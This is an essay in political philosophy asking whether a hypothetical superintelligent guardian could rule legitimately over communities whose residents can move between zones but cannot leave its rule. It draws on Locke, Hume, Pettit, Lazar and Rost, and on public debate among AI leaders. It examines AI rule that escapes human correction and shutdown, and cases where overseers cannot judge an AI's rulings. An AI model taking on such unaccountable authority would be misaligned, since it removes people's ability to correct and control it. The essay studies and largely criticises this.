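In 2023, while campaigning for president, Donald Trump promised to hold a contest and charter up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. After he took office, a group called the Freedom Cities Coalition and representatives of Próspera drafted legislation and met members of his administration. Good Authority reported in April 2025 that they wanted to exempt the cities from many state and federal laws. Only Congress or federal agencies could grant most of those exemptions, so people who had built a business on exit were again asking politicians for help. Romer said that Próspera, the example they offered, was "not even close" to a model for helping a country develop.

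The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan proposed a different order of events in *The Network State* (2022). A community would form online, collect money, buy pieces of land in many countries, and finally persuade existing states to recognise it. Most of these steps require nobody's permission, and an online community is far harder for a government to remove than a floating home. But existing states decide whether to grant recognition, and until they do, members living on the community's land are under the law of the country it is in. Srinivasan's Network School, which opened in 2024, occupies a hotel in Malaysia, where its students need visas like other foreigners.

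This may be enough for people who mainly want company, since they can live among others who share their interests and leave if they get bored. But people who want to change the laws on medicine or taxes have to deal with a government, as the founders of Próspera did.

### What a guardian would change

All of these founders still needed a say in the decisions of the state above them. Their jurisdictions lasted while that state allowed them to, and when it withdrew permission, the founders negotiated, sued or left. These are only a handful of cases, and founders chose Honduras partly because its government was weak enough to want them, which also made its promises unreliable. A study of zones in richer, more stable countries might find fewer reversals, but it is unlikely to find a zone that survived its host's determined opposition.

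A guardian might be a far better host than Honduras. Most of Próspera's trouble came from a change of government, and a guardian that works as designed would not lose an election or replace its judges. It would be the guarantor that Romer wanted and Honduras never had. If it promised Harbour fifty years of stable rules, investors could believe it, and Harbour's company would not need a trade treaty or sympathetic judges on the Supreme Court.

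Founders would still have to obtain the promise. Someone who wanted to start a fourth zone would need the guardian to grant land, boundaries and a ruling on which local laws the common rules allow. Honduras approved Próspera because it hoped for jobs and investment, and China's leaders tolerated Shenzhen's auction because they wanted growth, but a guardian would not need any of these from founders. They would have to persuade it that the zone was a good idea, or hope that the guardian's designers had already told it to agree.

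If a superintelligent guardian refused the founders of a new community, or broke a promise to them, they would have no recourse, because the guardian would have no equal to sign a treaty with. Próspera, by contrast, could go to arbitrators whom Honduras did not control, and could hope for help from Washington.

People living under the guardian also couldn't do what Honduran voters did. Most of the people who ended the ZEDE law lived outside the zones and believed their country had given away something that belonged to them. They may have been wrong about what the zones would bring, and investors who had trusted the state lost money. But they could reverse a decision that an earlier government had made without much regard for their wishes. If the guardian had promised Harbour a stretch of coast that people in Orchard also used, it would keep its promise however Orchard voted.

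## Does freedom to leave make unchosen rule legitimate?

Hondurans could reverse a promise that an earlier government had made in their name, but people under a guardian would have no such power. Even a guardian that kept every promise might have had no right to make those promises. Imagining a guardian that rules well helps separate the question of its right to rule from the question of how well it rules.

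Suppose the brewer, now settled in Harbour, wants to use a new engineered yeast, and the guardian bans it in all three zones. The ban is good because the yeast would have spread to grain fields within a few years and caused a famine. The guardian never explains this, and nobody can overrule it. The brewer loses a better beer but is safer than she would have been. Does the guardian have a right to stop her, and does she have any duty to obey?

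### Staying as a way of agreeing

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution and refuses a friend's offer to help him escape. He imagines the Laws of Athens arguing that, by staying in the city, he had agreed to obey. Any adult who disliked Athens was free to take his property and go elsewhere, but Socrates had stayed for seventy years and had hardly left even to travel. The Laws add that an Athenian who thought the city was wrong could try to persuade it, so Socrates had a say as well as the freedom to leave.

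John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Since few people expressly agree to a government, he also allowed *tacit consent*, which people give through their actions. Justice Harvard's *Consenting Adults* explains how Locke used this idea to defend taxes. On his view, people who choose to live in a society consent to the taxes its majority passes, so those taxes don't take the minority's property without their consent.

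Locke set a low standard for tacit consent. He thought that lodging somewhere for a week, or just travelling on the highway, obliged a person to obey the local government while there. But he also thought that people who had consented only tacitly were free to give up their land and leave, either to join another commonwealth or to found a new one in some unoccupied part of the world.

If a guardian covers the whole Earth, there is no other commonwealth to join and no unoccupied land to settle. By Locke's low standard, the brewer consented to the guardian when she took the road from Abbey to Harbour. But if using a road counts as consent and every road belongs to the same framework, she had no way to refuse, so using the road is no evidence that she agreed.

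### Moving between cabins

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), accepted that consent is the best foundation a government can have, but thought that hardly any government had ever had it. He argued that staying in a country can imply consent only if people believe they have a choice, and that most people instead think they owe allegiance to their government because they were born under it. He added that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. That man does not freely accept the captain's authority just by staying on board.

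A rich guardian could solve the peasant's problems by giving him money, an interpreter and a flight to any zone he liked. But the guardian would still rule every zone, so the peasant could only choose where to live under that rule. Similarly, if the man on the ship wakes up, dislikes his cabin and finds a better one, he has made a real choice about cabins, but he hasn't agreed to the captain's command. The fact that he turned down other cabins doesn't show that he has.

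Freedom to move between communities also makes it harder to notice that people never consented to the superintelligence's rule. If there were only one community, anyone could see that people were stuck with its rules. When people regularly choose among a thousand communities, it is easy to assume that they also chose the rules that apply in all of them.

Hume's other examples fit the framework closely. He imagined a group who leave home to settle an uninhabited region, hoping to recover their natural freedom, and find that their prince still claims them as subjects. Anyone who founded a fourth zone would be in the same position. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who knows a country's ruler and laws before settling there. The brewer's move to Harbour is very like this, so Harbour's company has a fairly good claim to her obedience. Its claim is better than the one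 Abbey's council has to her niece's obedience, since the niece was born in Abbey. But the brewer was under the guardian both before and after she moved, so her move gives the guardian no such claim.

### Take it or leave it

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) examines a case where leaving is easier. Social networks, search engines and chatbots control what their users can see and do, and so govern part of their lives. Each has at least some competitors, so a user who dislikes one can switch to another or start a new one. Lazar makes three objections to the idea that being able to leave gives the companies a right to govern.

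The first is that individual consent has limits. Sometimes other people's choices mean that a person's refusal makes no difference. Suppose all of the framework's 300 residents except the brewer let the guardian read their messages. It would learn nearly everything about her from her friends, so she might as well agree and take the benefits. Her consent would show only that she preferred the benefits to nothing. Lazar adds that some goods belong to a group, and that authority to pursue them has to come from the group's support. Safety from the yeast is such a good, because the guardian cannot protect Orchard's fields without restricting brewers in Harbour. The objection is weaker for a local rule that affects only the people who chose it, such as a ban on drinking at home in a zone whose residents moved there to stop drinking.

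Lazar's next objection is that staying gives a ruler authority only if there was a reasonable alternative. A choice between two awful regimes gives neither a right to rule. So Abbey can claim authority over people who could have moved to Orchard only if Orchard is acceptable. If Orchard is acceptable only because people could move to Abbey, the argument is circular. At least one zone must have authority on other grounds, such as Orchard's elections. Abbey could then govern carelessly and still claim authority because its residents could have moved to Orchard, whose better government Abbey does nothing to provide. Lazar thinks this is unjust, and suggests that badly run platforms may even make it more expensive for their rivals to govern well. The guardian cannot make even this dubious claim to authority, because there is no second framework people could move to.

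Lazar also objects that the argument from exit addresses only liberty. He cares about two other values, equality between people and *collective self-determination*, which means that people jointly shape the terms on which they live together. People may be free to leave if they reject a ruler's terms, but the ruler still stands above them and makes all the decisions.

One reply is that people often accept such terms. Violinists join orchestras without electing the conductor, and few would call the conductor a tyrant. Lazar would probably answer that the conductor has far less power. He thinks rulers must meet higher standards when more important interests are at stake, when they govern more of people's choices, and when fewer people hold the power. A conductor controls only part of a violinist's life, while a guardian could govern everyone's whole life and answer to no one.

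Lazar would ask three things about the yeast ban: what the guardian uses its power for, how it uses that power, and who gave it the right to rule. The ban passes the first test, since it prevents a famine. But nobody can check whether the guardian applies its rules consistently or challenge it when it doesn't, and the people under it never authorised it to rule. Publishing its reasons and hearing appeals would not fully satisfy Lazar. He thinks a benevolent ruler who follows fair procedures is still authoritarian, and that authority has to come from the community through democratic procedures.

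Lazar allows exceptions for emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to meet a grave and urgent threat. A defender of the guardian could say that engineered organisms and rival superintelligences are a permanent emergency. The guardian might sometimes have to withhold its reasons, since explaining how the yeast causes famine could teach somebody to cause one. But Lazar thinks emergencies should be rare, and that nobody should override objections to unaccountable power that they could resolve without unreasonable sacrifice. The guardian could explain most of the common rules without endangering anybody.

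Lazar would base authority partly on people's opportunities to resist. If people can resist a ruler without great hardship, by voting or in less formal ways, and they don't, they have endorsed the ruler to some extent. This resembles tacit consent, except that these people have passed up a chance to change the rule itself. The brewer never had a chance to change the yeast ban, even if she could have moved to many other zones.

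Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world whose designers have removed every option they disapprove of, to show how completely resistance could disappear. If someone attempts an assault there, it fails. The inhabitants have no laws to obey, but Lazar thinks we should still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. Ordinary governments have to publish their laws because they rely on most people following them voluntarily, and people who object can break a law openly and invite others to join them. Lazar calls these the law's "accidental virtues". A guardian that could ruin every batch of the yeast overnight would not need to announce a ban, and the brewer would know only that her beer never fermented.

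### Power that people can walk away from

Political philosophers known as republicans would object to the guardian even if it never interfered with anyone. They define freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being vulnerable to someone else's arbitrary will (Spitz 2017, *Les impasses du républicanisme de marché*). A slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

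The republican philosopher Philip Pettit holds that interference is not always domination. Suppose a man who is trying to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If he asks for it that evening and she refuses, she is interfering with him, but on his instructions. If she had taken the key without asking, to protect his health, she would have been imposing her will on him, even if she was right that drink was bad for him. The guardian's yeast ban is like the second case.

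The guardian's defenders could appeal to Pettit's earlier work, in which interference is not arbitrary if it follows the interests and ideas of the people affected. A good guardian might understand the brewer's interests better than she does, although it has never asked for her ideas. But Pettit's later work also requires that people share equally in controlling their government, and that their control not depend on the government's willingness to cooperate. If the guardian rules well only because its designers gave it good values, people depend on its character much as the slave depends on the master's.

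People might depend more safely on a guardian than on a master, because its values might not change the way a master's mood can. Lazar measures liberty by the risk of wrongful interference, and doubts that anyone can or should remove the mere possibility of it. By that measure, a guardian that was extremely unlikely to interfere wrongfully would pose little threat to liberty. His objections about equality and self-determination would still apply.

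In *Exit Left*, the political theorist Robert S. Taylor (2017) shares Pettit's ideal but thinks republicans have relied too heavily on voice to achieve it. Suppose many people offered to look after cupboard keys, and the drinker could change keepers whenever he liked. A careless or bossy keeper would lose customers, and the drinker would not have to explain to anyone what he wanted.

Taylor applies this to local government using Tiebout's model. Officials who demanded bribes would lose residents and their taxes, so they would no longer have the power republicans want to abolish, the power to interfere with people and get away with it. Moving costs money, so Taylor proposes vouchers to help poor people relocate. He accepts that local elections would still be needed, because real places will never compete as perfectly as the model assumes.

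Pettit concedes part of this. In a passage Taylor quotes, he writes that people who could set an arrangement aside at will would have "a certain sort of control" over it. But he rejects a general right of exit from the state, because a state that anyone could leave on a whim could not reliably make and enforce law. Taylor replies that federations already let people leave any of their parts without weakening the law in those parts. This is a good answer for zones, but it gives no reason to think a right to leave the whole federation would be workable.

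Pettit has three tests for whether people control their government. Taylor argues that communities competing for residents in an ideal market would pass all three. The guardian in the yeast case fails at least one of them.

| Pettit's test | A zone in Taylor's ideal market | The guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Does each person have a part in the control? | Yes, because anyone can change her government by moving | No, because everyone has the same guardian wherever she moves |
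| Does the control work even if the ruler would rather ignore it? | Yes, because a bad government loses taxpayers | No, because it loses nothing when people move |
| Can people put unwelcome results down to bad luck and not to someone else's will? | Yes, if there are simply too few zones to suit everybody exactly | No, because the guardian chose the ban and nobody could make it choose otherwise |

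Taylor thinks exit already does little to restrain national governments, because emigration is too hard for almost everyone except rich people and large companies, so people have to rely on votes and constitutions. He does not claim that exit can control a power with no competitor. Local exit also depends on national votes, since the national government pays for the vouchers and makes communities compete. In his model, the market for residents can mostly run by itself, but the people's representatives watch it and can step in when it fails. Partly for this reason, he thinks the minimal frameworks of Nozick and Kukathas, which offer only a formal right to leave, do not address the problem of arbitrary power and even make it worse.

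Taylor also discusses world government, following Immanuel Kant, who was drawn to the idea as a way of ending war but feared that a world state would become a "soulless despotism". Kant also expected its laws to weaken as it grew, until anarchy returned. He settled for a league of free states. A superintelligence could presumably enforce its rules equally well in every zone, however distant, which would remove the danger of anarchy but not of despotism. Taylor recommends free trade and free migration between many separate states, and would leave any world state to later generations with more experience of governing globally.

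Republicans could still see some merit in the guardian. In *Commercial Republicanism*, Taylor (2024) distinguishes domination by states from domination by other citizens. A guardian could prevent much of both by stopping wars, protecting people from violent husbands and releasing prisoners of cruel zones. In the earlier book, Taylor wants to reduce total domination, public and private, and expects republicans to disagree about how to weigh the two. Someone who had escaped a brutal government might reasonably prefer a silent guardian to any human government, but that preference would not give the guardian a right to rule.

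### Rule that may not need permission

Perhaps the guardian doesn't need anyone's consent, just as a passer-by doesn't need consent to stop a man from poisoning a well. Nozick, whose framework does little more than protect people's rights, starts from a similar thought in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He argues that a state's power to coerce people without their consent is legitimate only because some moral prohibitions may be enforced. On this view, the guardian may stop Abbey from attacking Harbour even if Abbey never agreed to the rule. It may also stop the brewer from using the yeast, since she had no right to ruin other people's fields.

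This is the best argument for a guardian nobody voted for, and it works well for rules against clear harms such as poisoning wells. It works less well if the yeast has only one chance in a thousand of reaching the fields. Then somebody has to decide whether a better beer is worth that risk, and people who agree that poisoning is wrong may disagree about the answer. Nozick writes that where moral philosophy is unclear and people's judgements differ, one might think politics was the right place to deal with the problem. He would not accept the guardian's silence either, because he argues later in the book that people may resist a system of justice unless someone shows them that its procedures are reliable and fair.

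Others would justify the guardian by its results. As Lazar summarises his view, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought we have reason to obey the law when obeying it reliably leads to better decisions than judging for ourselves. Suppose the brewer would release 10 out of 100 dangerous organisms if she decided for herself, and the guardian would release none. She would be wise to follow its rulings without knowing the reasons, as she might follow a heart specialist's advice. But the specialist's knowledge doesn't give him the right to force pills on her. She also needs some way to find out that the guardian is so reliable. No famine happens whether a ban prevented one or was unnecessary, so if the guardian never explains its rulings, she may be unable to tell its good bans from its pointless ones.

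Hume gives the guardian's defenders more help. He imagined a prince who forbade emigration because so many people were leaving that the country might empty. Hume thought the ban would be reasonable and that the subjects would still owe the prince allegiance, even though they could no longer leave. Allegiance therefore needed a basis besides consent, and he argued that people owe it because society cannot survive without government. If consent were the only basis, almost no government in history would have been legitimate, and very few people alive today have agreed to their country's constitution.

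So a lack of consent is not enough to condemn the guardian. But Hume's argument shows only that people need some government. A guardian that explained its rules and let people overturn them might keep the peace just as well as a silent one, in which case the need for peace would not justify the silence. His argument gives people under an existing guardian a reason not to wreck it, but it gives people still deciding what kind to build much less reason to choose a silent one.

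Another defence is that people have little reason to mind having no vote, because a vote would give them so little control. Somin estimates that one person has only a tiny chance of deciding an American presidential election, and each voter's share of control would be far smaller among eight billion people.

One answer is that people can lose a great deal together even when each loses almost nothing. Suppose five billion of the eight billion want to lift the yeast ban. They would lift it if they could vote, although no single ballot would decide the matter. Without a vote, they can do nothing, even together. Lazar also argues that people who have authorised a ruler have less reason to complain when it makes an honest mistake. If the guardian were wrong about the yeast, the brewer could lose her business because of a decision she had no part in authorising.

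But in this example the guardian is right, and the five billion people's vote would lead to a famine. Anyone who thinks the common rules need people's approval has to accept that people will sometimes withhold it from good rules, and that others may die as a result. Lazar's exception for emergencies would cover some of these cases, but not a guardian that overruled people whenever it knew better, since a superintelligence might know better about nearly everything.

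### Citizens, subjects and tenants

In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) writes that the ability to leave makes a person a citizen rather than a subject. She is discussing AI companies, where a customer who has spent months teaching a system about her work cannot take that history to a rival. Stanger wants it to be as portable as a phone number. She thinks portability would turn other safeguards, such as privacy, into rights, presumably because a company that broke its promises could then lose its customers.

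By Stanger's definition, the brewer is a citizen of Harbour and a subject of the guardian. Stanger doesn't think exit is enough either, since she complains that people who depend on AI companies have neither exit nor voice. She wants many small AI systems, each accountable to the community that uses it and shut down on a fixed date unless that community renews it. She also writes that a benevolent dictatorship is still a dictatorship, which is hard to reconcile with accepting the guardian because its rules are good.

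Stanger and Lazar both use the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post. Lazar thinks the board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it lacks authority to govern because a company simply decided to create it. Stanger reports that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting or warning the board. Even if a guardian's designers gave it a court with excellent judges, the court would still depend on whoever had decided what it could review.

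Kevin Carson, who attacks Yarvin's Patchwork in a 2025 essay, doesn't object to exit itself. He thinks getting around a bad policy is often easier than changing it through politics. But he argues that some things can have only one policy at a time. People who share a workplace, a housing block or a local power grid can't each follow a separate rule about when to switch off the power for repairs. If they have no vote, the owner decides, and everyone else has to submit or leave. Carson compares this to feudalism, and thinks real freedom includes a say in the decisions that affect people where they live now.

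He may be too hard on the zones. A tenant in Harbour might have lived in Orchard, found the meetings tedious, and moved because she preferred low rents to a vote. It seems odd to call her a serf if she knew what she would get in return for her vote and can recover it by moving back whenever she likes.

Carson's argument applies much better to the common rules. The yeast ban has to hold everywhere because one brewery could infect every field, so the framework is like a single power grid. The brewer doesn't have even the freedom of Carson's tenants, who can leave a landlord they dislike, because there is nowhere to go outside the guardian's rule.

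## How could people get a say over the common rules and keep the zones?

Residents of the three zones could vote on the common rules and keep their local laws, just as people who share a power grid can vote on when to switch it off for repairs and still run their own homes. There are several ways to arrange this, and some would give people much less power than they appear to.

Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, distinguish two kinds of voice in online communities. *Affective voice* is the expression of feelings to move others, as in a complaint or a viral post. *Effective voice* has a binding result under a known procedure, as a vote does. Affective voice can be powerful, as when a revolt by Reddit's users brought down the company's chief executive, but the people in charge can usually ignore it.

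A procedure can also look effective when it isn't. In 2009 Facebook held a vote on changes to its policies and agreed to follow the result if 30 percent of active users took part. That required 60 million voters, but only about 600,000 people voted. So it makes sense to ask what would happen under any scheme if residents voted for something the guardian's designers disliked.

### A council of zones

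Abbey, Orchard and Harbour could send members to a council that could change the common rules, and the designers could build the guardian to enforce whatever the council decided. When the guardian banned the brewer's heart software, moving didn't help her, but a council could lift the ban.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a weaker arrangement in the European Union. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed EU law deals with something the member states should handle themselves. If the objections carry a third of the votes, known as a "yellow card", the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because the proposal lacked support among the member governments, not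 because it accepted the objections. A council with only this power could make the guardian think again about medical software, but couldn't make it change anything.

If the council's decisions were binding, its voting rule would matter a lot. In the earlier example, 120 of the 300 residents objected to the software ban, most of them in Orchard, and 110 objected to the shared curriculum, most of them in Abbey. With one vote per zone, Orchard and Abbey could agree to repeal both rules, although 180 residents had no objection to the first and 190 had none to the second. Switzerland guards against this by requiring a majority of voters as well as a majority of cantons to amend its constitution.

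A council of zone governments would also make it easier for those governments to form the tax cartel that Brennan and Buchanan feared. Abbey's seat would presumably go to a member of the clergy. Residents would be safer if they elected the council members themselves, or if any new common rule needed their approval in a ballot.

### Renewing the guardian

Residents could also vote every ten years on whether to keep the guardian at all. Ancient Rome similarly limited its emergency dictators to six-month terms. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Rost points out that a Roman dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't. A guardian would step down only because its designers had built it to.

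The vote is worth little unless residents have an acceptable alternative. Suppose they value the present guardian at −15 and having no guardian at −100, because they expect a war without one. They will renew the present guardian every time. They would choose a corrected version worth 10 if one were ready, but the second common rule forbids anyone to build it. The rule would need an exception for a successor that residents had approved, and the present guardian would have to let people build it.

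The developers of the programming language Python managed a change of this kind. Frey and Schneider recount that, after decades under a "benevolent dictator", the developers spent months looking for a replacement and then chose an elected board by referendum. Nobody was in danger while they decided, but the zones might need the old guardian to stay on as a caretaker during such a change, with no power to alter the rules.

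### Letting the public draft the rules

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic employees had put together the one in use at the time.

For the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults, chosen to match the country's population by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot runs without the screening had produced poor data. Participants voted on each other's statements about how the AI should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

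The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they judged irrelevant or offensive, which left 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, and the cutoff turned out to be 0.723. A statement backed by 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would score 0.72 and just miss the cutoff. This scoring makes it hard for a large group to impose its views on a small one. If one group were twice as large as the other, a statement supported by everyone in the large group and half of the small one would score only 0.5, even though 83 percent of all participants agreed with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still calls the process a kind of majority rule, because people who disagree with a principle that passes have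 to live with it.

Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the results, puts the overlap between the two documents at roughly half. The public's version gave more weight to objectivity and to accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and maths, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. This is good evidence that ordinary people can write principles that work as well as a company's or better, at least for a chatbot.

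But the organisers decided what counted as a principle, and removed, for example, a proposal to restrict access to AI for people with criminal records. Two other statements, one putting the common good first and one putting individual liberty first, failed because the groups didn't agree on them. Unlike a chatbot, a guardian can't manage without an answer to which of the two comes first.

The same scoring would produce a deadlock in the zones. Lifting the software ban is supported by 90 percent of Orchard, 10 percent of Abbey and 20 percent of Harbour, so it scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018. If everyone else wants to keep the ban, keeping it scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072. Both scores are far too low to pass. The outcome would depend on whether a common rule applies until people repeal it or only once they approve it, and somebody has to settle that before the first vote.

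The public's votes decided how Anthropic trained an experimental model, but they didn't bind the company. When it released its Claude 3 models in 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research. In January 2026 it replaced the constitution with a new one it had written. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, calls documents like this memos, because the company writes them, interprets them, enforces them and can rewrite them at any time. The essay suggests a constitutional convention at which companies, researchers, governments and civil society would negotiate binding rules.

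Even if the text were binding, the machine might not follow it. *C3AI* (2025) reports that earlier research on this kind of training had not investigated how far a model follows each specific principle. If the public wrote "allow medical software" into the guardian's principles, it would also need a way to check that the training had worked.

### A delegate for every culture

The AI agents in Ramsahoye's world parliament might hold a form of legal personhood. They would look for what Ramsahoye calls a "coherent blended volition", a set of values that every side recognises as including its own. The agents could consider far more compromises than a human council could. They might find, for example, that Harbour would accept medical software if it ran only on machines not connected to anything else.

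The early evidence on AI delegates is discouraging. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes an experiment in which agents with different goals had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done. In other tests, agents given dull, repetitive work changed the political views they expressed, and small changes in wording could reverse an AI's advice on shareholder votes. Better models may well not have these problems. The essay's concern that an agent might not lodge a complaint against the company that owns the model it runs on is harder to dismiss. A delegate supplied by the guardian would be in the same position whenever someone asked it to oppose the guardian.

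A delegate for a whole culture also leaves out people like the engineer, whose neighbours mostly disagree with him. Frey and Schneider discuss "liquid democracy", in which people either vote on a proposal themselves or give their vote on that subject to someone they trust. The engineer could then vote on the superintelligence ban himself and leave taxes to an AI agent of his choice. This would give him effective voice only if the guardian had to obey the result.

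### A choice of guardians

In the 1990s the economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed overlapping governments for Europe. Each would do one job, such as running schools or supplying water, and would compete with others for members. A village could leave its school authority for a better one without anyone moving. Members would also vote in each authority they belonged to and pay taxes to it.

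If several guardians competed like this, people could leave one without leaving their zone. The common rules are worth −15 to the brewer under a guardian that bans her heart software. If another guardian allows the software and is worth 6 to her, she can switch, stay in Harbour and be 21 better off. Her switch would also clearly show what she thinks of the ban, which her moves between zones could never do.

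This would work for jobs like settling contract disputes or approving medicines for people who choose to take them. It wouldn't work for the yeast, because a brewer could sign up with a guardian that permitted the yeast and ruin the fields of people who had signed up with another. The guardians would need a treaty on such dangers, and nobody could leave it. They might also fight each other, or agree to stop competing. And since guardians don't need taxpayers, they would mind losing members only if their designers had made them care.

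Rost mentions a different use for several superintelligences, as checks on one another. For instance, three of them might have to agree before any common rule became broader. That could have saved the brewer's heart software, but it would protect residents without giving them a say.

### A way out of the framework

Ramsahoye calls the ability to found a new community a "true right of exit", but a new zone would still be under the common rules. To let people leave those rules too, the guardian could set aside territory, perhaps on Mars, where it enforced only the ban on rival superintelligences. It could give transport and a fair share of resources to everyone who left.

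This would help people who could bear to go. It would also give everyone else something to compare the framework with, as Western Europe did for people under communism. If settlers on Mars used medical software for twenty years without disasters, Orchard would have a strong argument against the ban. But those who stayed would gain no bargaining power, and the settlers' children would lose some protection. If the settlement later stopped people from leaving, no guardian would force it to let them go.

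### Rules that no vote should change

Suppose Abbey and Orchard are both losing residents, and they outvote Harbour to require official permission to leave a zone. This democratic decision would trap the brewer's niece in Abbey. A majority that can abolish exit can take away the only protection the common rules give people against their own zone. This is a good reason to protect the right to leave from any vote, as Nozick wanted. The right to vote needs the same protection, because a majority could otherwise abolish future elections.

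A reasonable test for making a rule permanent is whether people could later undo the mistake of dropping it. They can repeal a bad curriculum at the next vote, although some children will already have been taught it, but they probably couldn't recall a hostile superintelligence. However, making a rule permanent also makes its flaws permanent, and a council that may interpret the right to leave can weaken that right without changing its text.

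Requiring a very large majority is a compromise. If a change needs 80 percent of the 300 residents, any 61 of them can block it. A group that size could protect the right to leave, but it could also keep a harmful rule in place.

### When people can't judge the guardian

All of these schemes assume that people can tell whether the guardian is doing a good job. Rost argues that they may not be able to, in which case voice could be as empty as exit. He examines an arrangement that already includes much of what a reformer would ask for. It meets five conditions:

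1. An AI far more capable than any person or human institution in many areas of government has a defined role in a system with several levels.
2. A constitution limits it to particular tasks, such as watching for threats to human survival.
3. Lower levels of government keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
5. It needs regular reauthorisation.

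Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six tests, each of which he first tries out on an existing institution.

| Test | What it asks | Existing case | Problem with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it justify its power to the people under it? | An algorithm used in criminal sentencing | People can't follow its reasons |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Overseers can't judge the explanations |
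| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | It has to accept limits it could overcome |
| Non-domination | Can people contest what it does? | The European Commission | Its unchecked power comes from its abilities, so reform can't remove it |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels can't? | The EU's yellow card | It does nearly everything better, so its role keeps growing |
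| Resilience | Can the system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one machine |

He thinks better design might solve the problems with subsidiarity and resilience, and technical progress might solve those with accountability and corrigibility. He thinks political philosophy does not yet have an adequate theory of legitimacy or of non-domination, which he understands as Pettit does.

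Rost claims that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together. People would need to be able to assess a superintelligence's rulings to accept its reasons, judge its performance and know when to object. With a central bank, one check can work when another is weak. Legislators may not understand the bank's models, but they can see that prices are rising too fast, question the governor and appoint someone else. If three independent checks each miss a bad ruling 20 percent of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. But if every check relies on people's ability to assess the ruling, and they can't, all three will miss it together.

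Rost says people might not follow the guardian's thinking because they lack the tools to see it, which engineers could fix, or because it may be too complicated for any human. He expects the second problem, because a superintelligence that used only reasoning people could follow would lose much of its advantage. Judging the guardian by its results is also difficult, since it could influence the measures people use and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

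One could object that Rost assumes his conclusion, since he defines the AI as beyond human understanding and then applies tests from democratic theory that it is bound to fail. He replies that the tests don't fail everything, since central banks mostly pass the accountability test and the sentencing algorithm only partly fails the legitimacy test. He also asks of each failure whether the fault lies with the AI or with the theory. This is a fair defence of the tests, but the objection keeps some force. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once it stops overseers from evaluating the AI well enough for the usual checks to work, so it is nearly true by definition that the checks then fail. It is still an open question how clever a guardian could be before it reached that point.

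People can also judge some things without understanding how the guardian thinks. The brewer knows she has lost her heart software and her health is worse, though she can't judge the yeast ban from her own experience. So voting would be most useful on rules whose effects people experience themselves. Rost likewise suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

### The dispute of November 2026

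In late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report, described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that we would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

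Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, called the expectation that machines will take over a "silent consensus". In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry share this expectation because they think a takeover is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

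Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

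So none of the three executives publicly defends government by AI. Amodei's distinction is useful, but a guardian would make it hard to maintain. Working out whether a yeast could cause a famine is a task, while banning the yeast is an act of government. But if people can't check the finding and always act on it, whoever does the task in effect makes the rule.

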